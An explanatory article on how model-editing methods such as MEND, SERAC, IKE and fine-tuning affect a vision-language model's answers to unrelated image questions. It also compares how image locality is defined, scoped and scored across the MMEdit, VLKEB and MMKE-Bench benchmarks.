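# Image locality in editing vision-language models

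## How a vision-language model works and how it is edited

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, given a photograph and a question about which city it shows, the model answers with the name of a city. Model editing techniques change one such answer without retraining the model. A good edit changes the targeted answer and leaves the others alone, including answers about other images. Image locality measures this last property as the share of unrelated image questions that the edited model answers as it did before.

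Researchers developed the main editing methods for text-only language models and later applied them to models that also process images. *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for editing vision-language models, points out that the borrowed methods take no account of how image and text interact inside the model. Following one input from the picture to the answer helps show where that interaction happens.

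### From picture to answer

The models in this literature have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides a picture into small squares and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each square. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Huang and colleagues edit, uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. This encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 24 by 24 squares and produces 576 vectors. Each vector holds 1,024 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024).

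A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector that has a different length from the image vectors and whose numbers have different meanings. The connector converts the image vectors into vectors the language model can use. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single matrix W for this. If Z is the encoder's output, the language model receives H = W·Z, a sequence of image vectors that each have the same length as a token vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. Both connectors convert the vectors one by one and keep all of them.

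BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former, a network of 188 million parameters between the encoder and the language model. It contains 32 learned query vectors, which exchange information with each other and draw information from the encoder's output through cross-attention, a mechanism by which one set of vectors takes in a weighted mixture of another. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors whatever the resolution of the picture, and a linear layer brings them to the length of word vectors. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, the Q-Former reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768. Li and colleagues intended this bottleneck to pass on the visual information that matters most for the text, and the language model never receives what the Q-Former drops.

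The two designs also differ in which parts were trained on images. For BLIP-2, Li and colleagues trained only the Q-Former and the linear layer, an approach that the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as frozen backbones with a trainable bridge. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained the matrix W alone and then W together with the language model, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. LLaVA's language model has therefore adapted to image vectors, while BLIP-2's still has the weights of a text-only model.

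The model joins the image vectors and the text vectors into one sequence (in BLIP-2 the image vectors come first) and passes it through every layer of the language model. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, whether the vector there came from the image or the question. Attention lets later positions take in information from earlier ones, which is how the content of the image reaches the position where the answer begins. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

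In BLIP-2 and LLaVA, the same language weights process questions with and without a picture, so an edit to those weights can affect the answers to both. This sharing is a design choice. Flamingo, a predecessor that Li and colleagues discuss, adds cross-attention layers inside the language model to bring in the visual features.

### What editing is for

A model can reproduce errors from its training data, and some of what it learned goes out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) notes that retraining on corrected data is often impossible, because few people can reproduce training on that scale. An edit needs only one input and the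 output the model should give for it.

Editing a model with a single example is difficult because the example carries no information about which other answers should stay the same. In retraining, the other examples in the dataset preserve those answers. Mitchell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on one example, which means continuing ordinary training with that example alone, tends to overfit, even with a limit on how far the weights may move. When they mixed the original training data back in, the model preserved unrelated answers better, but the new answer did not generalize well to rephrased questions. This method also requires permanent access to the training set.

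The running example is a case from VLKEB that pairs a photograph of Wichita Falls, Texas, with the question "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" The unedited model answers Wichita Falls, and the edit must change the answer to Fort Smith, Arkansas. The new answer is false, which makes it useful for testing because an unedited model is unlikely to give it already. Huang and colleagues paired each entity with one that shares many of its relations in a knowledge graph, so that the replacement for a city is another city.

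The photograph, the question and the new answer make up the edit case. Its scope is the set of inputs whose answers should change. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea for text. Other photographs of Wichita Falls and other ways of asking what place the picture shows are in scope. A photograph of Dallas is out of scope, however similar the question is.

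### How the methods install the new answer

**Fine-tuning one module** is the simplest approach. It calculates which way to move each weight to make "Fort Smith" more probable, moves the weights slightly, and repeats. Huang and colleagues took between 10 and 30 steps, depending on the model. For a language-side edit, they changed only the last layer of the language model. For a visual-side edit, they changed the Q-Former in BLIP-2, the projection in LLaVA-1.5, or a late layer of the vision encoder in models of other designs. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) had earlier divided the model in the same way for its benchmark, MMEdit. The training objective includes only the Fort Smith answer, so nothing in it prevents the model's other answers from changing.

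**Knowledge Editor** predicts the weight change instead of searching for it step by step. De Cao and colleagues trained a hyper-network, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. It takes as input the text of the question, the old answer and the new answer, along with the gradient, which measures how the probability of the new answer changes with each weight. During training, the edited model had to give the new answer to the question and its paraphrases, while its output on a sample of other inputs, called protected inputs, had to stay within a set margin of the original. De Cao and colleagues applied the limit to the model's outputs because even a tiny change in the weights can alter many answers.

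Huang and colleagues used Knowledge Editor on the last layers of the language model. In the running example, the hyper-network would receive the words "Wichita Falls" and "Fort Smith" directly, but information about the photograph only through the gradient. It is less clear how much of Knowledge Editor's original protection remains when the method is applied to images. Huang and colleagues say it lacks MEND's locality constraint, whereas Cheng and colleagues say it takes image locality into account during training.

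**MEND**, the method of *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, also starts from the gradient. The gradient of a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has a hundred million entries, far too many for a small network to take as input. Mitchell and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fact that the gradient at each token is the product of two vectors, the input to the layer and the error signal at its output. A small editor network takes these two vectors and returns altered versions, whose product gives the change to the weights.

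MEND's editor networks must first be trained on many sample edits. For each sample, the training procedure applies the proposed weight change, then computes the probability of the new answer on an equivalent question and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities on an unrelated input. It adjusts the editor networks to raise the probability and lower the divergence. After training, making the Fort Smith edit takes a single forward and backward pass. Huang and colleagues used MEND to change the last three layers of the language model. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses MEND, with three unrelated inputs for each edit.

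**SERAC**, a system by Mitchell and colleagues, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a memory that stores the edits, a scope classifier, and a second model called the counterfactual model. For each question, the classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is at least one half, the counterfactual model answers, using the corresponding edit and the question as input. Otherwise the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of an edit and a question, labeled 1 if the question was in scope and 0 if it was not.

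For vision-language models, Huang and colleagues built the classifier from BERT, a text network. When the gate stays closed, the original model gives the same answer as before, so SERAC can change an unrelated answer only if the gate opens wrongly.

**IKE** (in-context knowledge editing) also leaves the weights unchanged. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) put the new fact into the prompt after worked demonstrations of how to treat a new fact. "Copy" demonstrations repeat the question that introduced the fact, with its new answer. "Update" demonstrations give the new answer to a rephrased question, and "retain" demonstrations pair the new fact with an unrelated question and its unchanged answer. A retriever picks demonstrations that resemble the edit and places the most similar ones last, closest to the question.

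Huang and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for every edit. IKE has no gate, and in their tests the statement about Fort Smith came before every question, related or not. The language model has to infer from the demonstrations whether the statement applies.

### Reliability, generality and text locality

Reliability is the share of edit cases on which the edited model gives the new answer. In the running example, the edit succeeds if the model answers "Fort Smith" when given the original photograph and question again. Cheng and colleagues measure success in two ways. Exact match requires the whole answer to be right, while their accuracy measure counts each correct token, so "Fort Worth" would get partial credit under accuracy but none under exact match.

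Generality is the share of rephrased questions, or other pictures of the same thing, for which the edited model also gives the new answer. For Wichita Falls, the *VLKEB data* contain a second photograph of the city and the rephrased question "What city is featured in the image?" The edited model should answer "Fort Smith" to both. Huang and colleagues used real photographs for the second pictures and checked by hand that each pair showed the same entity from different views. Cheng and colleagues had generated theirs with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Huang and colleagues object that such pictures may not match the originals in content.

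*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality more broadly, to include questions whose answers follow logically from the edited fact. If an edit makes the model identify the place in a picture as Fort Smith, the model should also say that the place is in Arkansas and no longer in Texas. Huang and colleagues score such consequences separately from generality, as portability.

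Text locality is the share of unrelated text-only questions that the edited model answers as it did before the edit. The Wichita Falls record includes a question about who sings the country song "I'm Gonna Hire a Wino to Decorate Our Home", with David Frizzell as the reference answer. The test compares the edited model's answer with the unedited model's and ignores the reference, so if the unedited model named the wrong singer, the edited model should name the same wrong singer. De Cao and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that people who run a model in production may have analysed and tested its predictions at length, and an edit that changes those predictions undoes that work. For MEND, Mitchell and colleagues measured locality by the change in the model's output probabilities, which also captures shifts too small to alter the answer.

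A text-only question, such as one about a singer, does not pass through the vision encoder or the connector. In a model like BLIP-2 or LLaVA, an edit confined to those parts therefore cannot affect text locality, and even a perfect text-locality score does not show that the model's answers about other photographs are unchanged. To test those answers, the Wichita Falls record includes another picture, of a different place, with the question "What city and state is depicted in the image?"

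## What it means for an edit to leave image answers alone

To count how many answers an edit leaves unchanged, researchers must decide which image questions are unrelated to the edit and when two answers are the same. Later work on these models builds on a formula by Cheng and colleagues, which leaves much of both decisions open.

### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

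image locality = E over (i, x, y) in D of 1{ f(i, x; θₑ) = f(i, x; θ) }

Here f is the model, which takes a picture i and a text x and returns an answer. The original weights are θ, and the weights after the edit are θₑ. D is a set of examples outside the edit's scope, each with a picture, a question and a reference answer y. The indicator 1{...} equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over D. If the edited model repeats its old answer on 150 of 200 questions, its image locality is 0.75, which papers usually print as 75.

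The comparison ignores the reference answer y, as it does for text locality. Each edit produces its own θₑ, so a benchmark score has to average over edits as well as questions. Cheng and colleagues write out both averages for text locality, but their formula for image locality omits the average over edits.

SERAC and IKE don't change the model's weights, so for them f(i, x; θₑ) has to mean the whole edited system, including SERAC's memory and gate or IKE's longer prompt. Otherwise both methods would score 100 by definition.

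### Four properties that image locality does not measure

Text locality uses the same comparison on questions without an image. The two scores can differ greatly. When Cheng and colleagues edited BLIP-2 with SERAC, the model kept all of its answers to unrelated text questions but under 3% of its answers to unrelated image questions.

Image locality also differs from correctness, since the edited model has to keep its old mistakes too. Some benchmarks for text-only models instead compare the edited model's answers with reference answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how an unedited Llama 3 model scored on the locality questions of two such benchmarks. An unedited model should get a perfect locality score, but this one gave the exact reference answer on only 21.3% of the questions in one benchmark and 0.2% in the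 other. Sometimes it did not know the answer, and sometimes it worded a right answer differently ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). On the second benchmark, the editing method AdaEdit raised this score from 0.2 to 10.0, although the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's on just 13.8% of the questions.

Generality requires the new answer to spread from the edit case to similar inputs, while locality requires the spread to stop somewhere, and the model can represent inputs on either side of that line in much the same way. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, compared pairs of related image questions and found some that put the model in similar internal states although people answer them very differently. An editor that spreads the new answer by similarity alone will get some of these wrong. Cheng and colleagues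 saw this tradeoff in their tests, where the memory-based methods were best at carrying the new answer over to new pictures but had very low image locality.

The fourth property is grounding, meaning that the answer still depends on the picture. Suppose someone asks what color the bananas in a photograph are, and the model answers "yellow" both before and after an edit. The pair scores 1, but the edited model might now get "yellow" from the word "bananas" and ignore the photograph. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, object to the usual locality tests because those tests check that the output is the same, not that the model still uses both inputs. A photograph of green bananas would expose the problem, because the unedited model would answer "green" and the edited one "yellow". The formula detects the loss of grounding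 only if D contains such a picture.

### When are two answers the same?

The simplest rule checks whether the answer string or the model's top-ranked output is the same before and after the edit. It is easy to interpret and stays close to the definition. A variant gives credit for each matching token, as the accuracy measure for reliability does.

Token scores can be misleadingly high if the evaluation uses teacher forcing, which means the program feeds the model the earlier tokens of the expected answer and checks only the next one. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues collected questions on which Llama 3's own answer disagreed with the reference, and under teacher forcing the model still got 37.6% of the tokens right.

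A second approach compares probabilities. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and edited models and converts it into a score, exp(−KL). Identical probabilities give a divergence of 0 and a score of 1. A divergence of 0.1 gives a score of about 0.90, and 0.7 gives about 0.50.

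The score also depends on which model the edited model is compared with. Cheng and colleagues use the original model. Li and colleagues, who study long series of edits, compare the model after each edit with the model just before that edit. With this second method, a hundred edits can each score 0.99 and still add up to a large change from the original. A model damaged by earlier edits can also score well if the next edit leaves its answers the same.

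Liu and colleagues tested how well different scores detect a known change. They used MEMIT, an editing method with an explicit penalty for disturbing other knowledge, and weakened the penalty by a factor of 10,000. On one benchmark, the reference-answer score stayed between 22.2% and 23.8%, while agreement on the most probable next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1% and the divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552. Agreement on the top token is also a matching rule, so the reference-answer score seems to be insensitive because of its reference answers, not because it uses matching. As they acknowledge, they measured only the first token after the question and so missed changes later in the answer.

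*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on editing both text and image representations, gives a stricter formula. An edit scores a point only if the model's answers before and after it both match the reference. Even an unedited model would lose a point for every question it gets wrong, so the score mixes the damage done by the edit with the model's prior ability. Shi and colleagues probably did not compute their results this way. They report a text locality of 100 for several edits, which under the printed formula would mean that the model answered every unrelated text question correctly. More likely, they counted unchanged answers, as Cheng and colleagues did.

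An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a model that is asked which place a picture shows can answer only Dallas, Fort Smith or Houston. The table gives the probabilities of these answers, in that order, before and after the Fort Smith edit.

| Picture | Before | After | Same answer | exp(−KL) | Same and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, clear view | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.43, 0.02 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
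| Houston | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dallas, blurred view | 0.49, 0.03, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.03, 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The same edit scores 67, 81 or 33, depending on the measure. On the clear view of Dallas, the edit raised the probability of Fort Smith from 3% to 43%, and only the divergence reflects this change. The edit had no effect on the Houston picture, but the strict formula lowers its score for a mistake the model was already making. On the blurred view, a shift of one percentage point changes the top answer because two answers were nearly tied, so matching gives the lowest possible score to a negligible change.

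The right rule depends on the purpose. Matching measures what matters to a user who sees only the answers, and divergence is a useful warning of changes that don't yet show in those answers. The strict formula measures how often the edited model's answers are both unchanged and correct.

Han and colleagues use a looser rule for inputs that resemble the edit case, accepting any answer except the one the edit installed. In the running example, a model that started calling Dallas "Houston" would pass. Under the rule as written, a model would fail if it answered "Fort Smith" to a photograph of the real Fort Smith.

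### An editor that does nothing

An editor that leaves the model unchanged has an image locality of 100. Cheng and colleagues report that the unedited BLIP-2 scores 100 on text and image locality and 0 on reliability for question answering. If an edit is meant to produce the answer "Fort Smith", an editor that makes the model give that answer to every input has perfect reliability and generality for the edit, but its image locality is close to 0.

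Real methods can score high on locality while making few of the requested edits. Li and colleagues write each edit through a fixed matrix and tried several ways of choosing it. With one random choice, Xavier initialization, a single edit to LLaVA-1.5 left both localities at 100 but had a reliability of only 5.88. Liu and colleagues compared ten text-only methods on one benchmark. WISE would rank first by locality alone, with 97.7% agreement on the top token, but it installed the fewest edits, 18.0%, and the unedited model already gave the new answer in 7.6% of cases. MEMIT installed 97.4% of the edits and kept 76.8% agreement.

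Papers often average five scores: reliability, text and image generality, and text and image locality. An editor that does nothing still averages 40 if the model starts with none of the new answers, because it scores 100 on both locality measures and 0 on the other three. After 100 successive edits to BLIP-2 with MEND, Li and colleagues measured an image locality of 77.20 and a reliability of 1.00. The average was 34.12, which is below the 40 for not editing. Image locality is therefore useful for comparing editors only when they produce the new answer, and carry it over to equivalent inputs, about equally often.

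### Where does the scope end?

The formula assumes that D contains only inputs outside the scope. In their paper on SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues define an input as in scope if the edit affects its "true label", but they admit that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. They therefore have the developer specify it with two functions, one that produces examples inside the scope and one that produces examples outside it. Some of the outside examples closely resemble the edit. For instance, if an edit changes the model's answer about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, its answer to the same question about USS Sumner should stay the same.

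The phrase "true label" is less helpful for the Wichita Falls edit, because the new answer is false. No fact settles what else would change if the photograph showed Fort Smith. The edit's scope depends on whether we read it as a claim about the photograph, that someone took it in Fort Smith, or about the city, that the place with these buildings is called Fort Smith.

Edits that correct real errors are easier to interpret because the facts determine which other inputs are in scope. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model calls a barrier a ladder and the edit corrects it. The edit's scope includes other barriers but not real ladders. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses only true answers as edit targets, while VLKEB and several other benchmarks use false ones.

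The same question about another city is the least controversial case. A photograph of Dallas is out of scope on either reading, so the model should answer as before. This is a problem only if the unedited model mistook the photograph for Wichita Falls. The formula then requires the edited model to keep answering "Wichita Falls", but an edit about that city might reasonably change the answer to "Fort Smith", since the model treats the two places as one. Benchmark makers have to decide whether scope depends on what a picture shows or on how the model identifies it, or else leave out pictures that the unedited model confuses with the edited subject.

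With the **same picture and another question**, whether the edit should affect the answer depends on the question. "Is it raining?" is out of scope because its answer doesn't depend on the city's name. "Which state is this?" is in scope because its answer does. A question like "Is this city near the Oklahoma border?" is harder to test, because the answer is "yes" for both Wichita Falls and Fort Smith, so an unchanged answer does not show whether the edit reached it. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate score, FG-Loc, for questions about the edited image whose answers should stay the same. Such a score is reliable only if someone correctly checks whether each question's answer depends on the edited fact.

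A **picture showing both cities**, such as a postcard with Wichita Falls on the left and Dallas on the right, is partly in scope. Asked which cities it shows, the model should change one name and keep the other. An unchanged answer or a plain "Fort Smith" would be only partly right, which a score of 0 or 1 for the whole answer can't show. If the edit is read as being about the photograph, the postcard may be out of scope altogether, since it is a different picture. A benchmark can ask about one half of the postcard at a time, score each name separately, or exclude such pictures.

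The two readings differ most on a new photograph of Wichita Falls. If the edit is about the city, the new photograph is in scope and the answer should be "Fort Smith", but if the edit is about one photograph, the answer for all others should stay "Wichita Falls". VLKEB uses the first reading and counts the case as generality, as does *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, which tests each edit on a held-out image of the same concept. This convention makes sense for a benchmark about knowledge, but it does not suit every correction. For example, a user who corrects the caption of one mislabeled holiday picture probably wants nothing else to change.

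The same convention also has to apply to the questions whose answers should change and the questions whose answers should not. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* picks its locality questions by their similarity to the edit, averaged over image and text. This makes the test harder, but a search for similar pictures can return another picture of the edited subject. Without a check on what each picture shows, the benchmark could then score the new answer as correct for one photograph of a city and the old answer as correct for another photograph of the same city.

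The question with no picture covers two cases. In one, someone asks "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" without supplying an image, so nothing in the input indicates Wichita Falls. Han and colleagues treat this question as out of scope and count the answer "Fort Smith" as a failure. This seems right, although the unedited model's answer may be an arbitrary guess, and strict locality would then require the edited model to repeat it.

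A question that names the subject in words, such as "In which state is Wichita Falls?", is more contentious. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* asks about a concept's visual attributes without an image and counts the results as portability, so a successful edit should affect the answers. *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal* (2025) argues more generally that an edit made in one modality should carry over to the other. This makes sense for an edit that teaches the model a fact about a thing, but an edit that only corrects how the model recognizes a thing gives no reason to change its text answers about that thing. The benchmark has to state which kind of edit it contains, because an unchanged answer counts as a success under locality and a failure under portability.

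These choices can change scores greatly. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of text-only models, scored the same editing methods on a standard set of neighboring prompts and on a harder set. The edited models correctly completed close to 80% of the standard prompts and 33% to 54% of the harder ones.

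## How image locality is tested and what the scores show

Benchmarks for image locality differ mainly in how they choose unrelated image questions. MMEdit (2023) draws them at random, VLKEB (2024) picks questions that resemble the edit, and MMKE-Bench (2025) reuses VLKEB's questions with a different kind of edit. MMEdit and VLKEB are now dated. They tested edits on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 (a relative of BLIP-2 with a larger language model), LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models, all from 2023 and under 10 billion parameters. Later work still uses their data and formulas, so their choices still affect newer scores.

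### Where the questions come from

Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit from items on which models did poorly. They took 8,439 question edits from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs, and 3,849 caption edits from the COCO collection. To measure text locality, they used 4,289 items from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions without pictures. For image locality, they used 5,046 items from OK-VQA, whose questions require both the picture and outside knowledge.

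OK-VQA questions are chosen without regard to the edit being tested. If an edit teaches the model that a certain object is a barrier and not a ladder, the image in a random question will rarely show a ladder. Such questions can detect widespread damage, but they seldom detect whether the model now confuses the edited object with similar-looking ones.

To make the test harder, Huang and colleagues started from MMKG, a knowledge graph that links entities such as cities, actors and universities to pictures. For each edit, they searched the unedited entities for pictures similar to the edited one. A GPT model then received only each entity's name, not its picture, and wrote two questions with that name as the answer. For the University of New Mexico, it wrote "What university is featured in the image?" Questions about edited and unedited entities are therefore much alike, and often only the picture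 distinguishes them.

VLKEB contains 8,174 edits, 5,000 for training editors and 3,174 for testing them. It has only 3,635 locality pictures, so some serve several edits. The text-locality questions again come from Natural Questions, and Huang and colleagues assigned them at random.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, argue that renaming an entity is too simple an edit and that existing methods already score close to 100 on it. Their benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge, each a picture with a free-form description, of three types:

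- Entity edits change several facts about a person or thing at once. The footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović, for example, gets a photograph of Wayne Rooney along with a false nationality and club.
- Semantic edits change what a gesture, action or sign means. In one of them, the assistant referee's offside signal gets the picture of the substitution signal and a new rule, under which play restarts from the penalty spot.
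- User-specific edits add personal information, such as how a toy puppet relates to its owner's habits.

Each edit has two reliability scores. Text reliability uses a question that makes sense without the picture, while image reliability uses a question that refers to the person, gesture or object "in the image".

For MMKE-Bench, Du and colleagues reused VLKEB's locality questions. Huang and colleagues had chosen each picture in VLKEB because it resembled one particular edit, but the edits in MMKE-Bench are different. An edit about an offside signal, for example, may be tested with a question about which city a picture shows. MMKE-Bench therefore tests mainly for widespread damage, as MMEdit does, although its questions come from VLKEB, the harder benchmark.

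### Text locality against image locality

The table gives the range of scores, in percent, across the models in each benchmark when researchers make one edit at a time. The MMEdit columns cover its question edits on two models, and the VLKEB columns cover five models. The MMKE-Bench columns cover three models, with scores averaged over the three types of edit.

| Method | MMEdit text | MMEdit image | VLKEB text | VLKEB image | MMKE-Bench text | MMKE-Bench image |
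|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 22–73 | 3–16 | 71–90 | 20–37 | 65–84 | 18–32 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 100 | 8–9 | 100 | 5–50 | 100 | 9–25 |
| Knowledge Editor | 94–97 | 66–68 | 56–77 | 12–53 | 72–80 | 12–20 |
| IKE | 13 | 2–4 | 58–70 | 10–17 | 50–72 | 13–19 |
| SERAC | 100 | 1–14 | 100 | 1–5 | 100 | 99–100 |
| MEND | 98–100 | 81–97 | 98–100 | 79–93 | 97–98 | 73–81 |

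Image locality scores are clearly lower than text locality scores in every case except SERAC on MMKE-Bench. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. A Natural Questions item has no picture and is usually about a different topic from the edit, whereas a VLKEB image question shares the edit's format, wording and often its kind of answer. To separate the effects of the picture and of similarity, a benchmark would also need text questions that resemble the edit, such as which city has a certain landmark.

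Comparing VLKEB with MMKE-Bench gives some idea of how much the similarity between image questions and edits matters. On VLKEB, where the image questions resemble the edits, BLIP-2 kept 19.90% of its image answers after language-side fine-tuning. On MMKE-Bench, where questions from the same pool don't resemble the edits, it kept between 19.25% and 21.47%, depending on the type of edit. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's image answers whether or not they were related to the edit. The edits also differ between the benchmarks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

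Fine-tuning the visual side leaves text locality at 100, as expected, but image locality is poor. On four of VLKEB's five models, it is lower than after fine-tuning the language side. The exception is mPLUG-Owl2, which kept 50% of its image answers after a visual-side edit and 34% after a language-side edit. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing the encoder or connector makes the model worse at telling similar pictures apart.

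MEND's results show that an editor can change language weights and still have good image locality. On VLKEB, MEND changes the last three layers of the language model, and language-side fine-tuning changes only the last. Both methods install at least 97.9% of the edits on every model. On LLaVA-1.5, they install almost the same share (99.54% for MEND and 99.59% for fine-tuning), but MEND preserves 90% of the unrelated image answers and fine-tuning preserves 29%. Neither the location of the change nor a failure to edit explains this difference. The most obvious remaining explanation is MEND's training, which penalizes changes to the edited model's outputs on unrelated inputs.

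MEND's score also depends on the type of edit. On MMEdit, BLIP-2 kept 96.65% of its OK-VQA answers after question edits but only 70.84% after caption edits. Caption edits may disturb more answers because a caption is a full sentence, so the edit has to change the probabilities of many more tokens. On MMKE-Bench, MEND preserves fewer answers than on VLKEB and installs much less of the new knowledge. Its image locality is between 73 and 81, and its image reliability averages only 30 to 46, compared with more than 98 on VLKEB.

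### Why SERAC's score reverses

SERAC has the lowest image locality of any method on VLKEB, scoring below 5 on every model, and the highest on MMKE-Bench, averaging above 99. Both benchmarks use the same locality questions. The difference probably comes from how SERAC's gate determines whether an edit applies.

In Huang and colleagues' version, the gate takes only text as input. Suppose its memory holds the Wichita Falls edit, with the question "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" A user then shows the model another city and asks "What city and state is depicted in the image?" The gate opens because the two questions are close in meaning and it has no access to the pictures, which are all that distinguish the cases. The counterfactual model then answers in place of the original. Even if it does not say "Fort Smith", its answer will often differ from the original model's.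 For BLIP-2, Huang and colleagues used a counterfactual model with 125 million parameters in place of a language model with 2.7 billion. A question about a country singer is very different from the edit, so the gate stays closed and text locality is 100.

Similar wording cannot be the whole explanation, because SERAC also does badly on MMEdit, whose questions are random. There, BLIP-2 kept 1.33% of its image answers and MiniGPT-4 kept 14.22%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to SERAC's training, which does not constrain image locality. Both explanations could be right if the gate's training examples of questions outside an edit's scope were all text-only. The gate could then have learned to open for almost any question that seems to be about a picture. Counting how often it opened on the OK-VQA questions would show whether it did.

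SERAC has high locality on MMKE-Bench, but its image reliability is the lowest of all six methods for every combination of model and edit type. Du and colleagues credit the high locality to accurate retrieval. However, an accurate gate would also give high reliability, because it would open for the edit cases and stay closed for everything else.

Its text reliability is even more telling. After visual-side fine-tuning, BLIP-2 scored 20.89 on text reliability for entity edits. This edit cannot change answers to questions without a picture, so 20.89 must be the unedited model's own score. (It is above zero because Du and colleagues give credit for each matching token.) With SERAC, the score was 20.90. The same comparison is possible for three models and three types of edit:

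| Model | Type of edit | Visual-side fine-tuning | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Entity | 20.89 | 20.90 |
| BLIP-2 | Semantic | 18.17 | 18.26 |
| BLIP-2 | User-specific | 7.46 | 7.46 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Entity | 31.89 | 31.88 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Semantic | 24.93 | 27.08 |
| MiniGPT-4 | User-specific | 21.07 | 21.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Entity | 35.72 | 35.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Semantic | 28.92 | 29.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | User-specific | 42.40 | 42.24 |

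In eight of the nine rows, the scores differ by no more than 0.16 points. The most likely reason is that SERAC rarely applied its edits, at least to text questions. This is an inference from the scores, since Du and colleagues do not report how often the gate opened. The scores would also be similar if the counterfactual model answered every question as well as the original, but such close agreement across three models would then be very unlikely.

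A second set of results in the same paper supports the inference. In the main results for semantic edits to LLaVA-1.5, SERAC scores 99.98 on image locality and 29.97 on image reliability. In the experiments on repeated edits, it scores 34.53 on image locality and 41.09 on image reliability when tested right after each edit. Image locality was far lower in the run where more edits took effect, as one would expect if the gate had opened more often. SERAC's near-perfect locality on MMKE-Bench therefore seems close to that of an editor that does nothing.

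### How far the figures agree

Published scores for the same method on the same model can differ by tens of points, and chance explains very little of the difference. MMEdit's question task has 2,093 test edits, so the standard error of a percentage is at most about 1.1 points if each edit counts as one independent trial.

MEND's image locality on BLIP-2 is 96.65 in the latest version of MMEdit but 65.15 in the tables of later papers, which probably copied an earlier version. The latest version's introduction still gives MEND's reliability on BLIP-2 as 92.6%, while its results table gives 99.40%, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues revised the table and forgot to update the introduction. If so, a new method may appear to beat MEND by 30 points only because it is compared with an outdated score.

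Knowledge Editor's scores also vary widely. It preserved 66% of BLIP-2's image answers on MMEdit and 12% on VLKEB, compared with 68% and 16% for MiniGPT-4. The two groups disagree about whether its training protects image answers, so they may have tested substantially different methods under the same name. VLKEB's harder questions could also lower the score, but they had no consistent effect on MEND, whose score fell from 97% to 89% on BLIP-2 and rose from 81% to 93% on MiniGPT-4.

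Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the settings. On MMEdit, fine-tuning the last language layer of BLIP-2 installed 59% of the edits, with an image locality of 3. On VLKEB, the same approach installed nearly all the edits, with an image locality of 20. On MMEdit, fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 installed only 0.1% of the edits but still changed 84% of the unrelated image answers. A later comparison reports an image locality of about 90 for fine-tuning, but with hardly any of the edits installed. A small weight change can leave both the edit case and the other answers as they were, while a large change in the wrong direction can ruin the other answers without producing the new one. Fine-tuning is therefore a fixed baseline only if the number of steps and the learning rate are also fixed.

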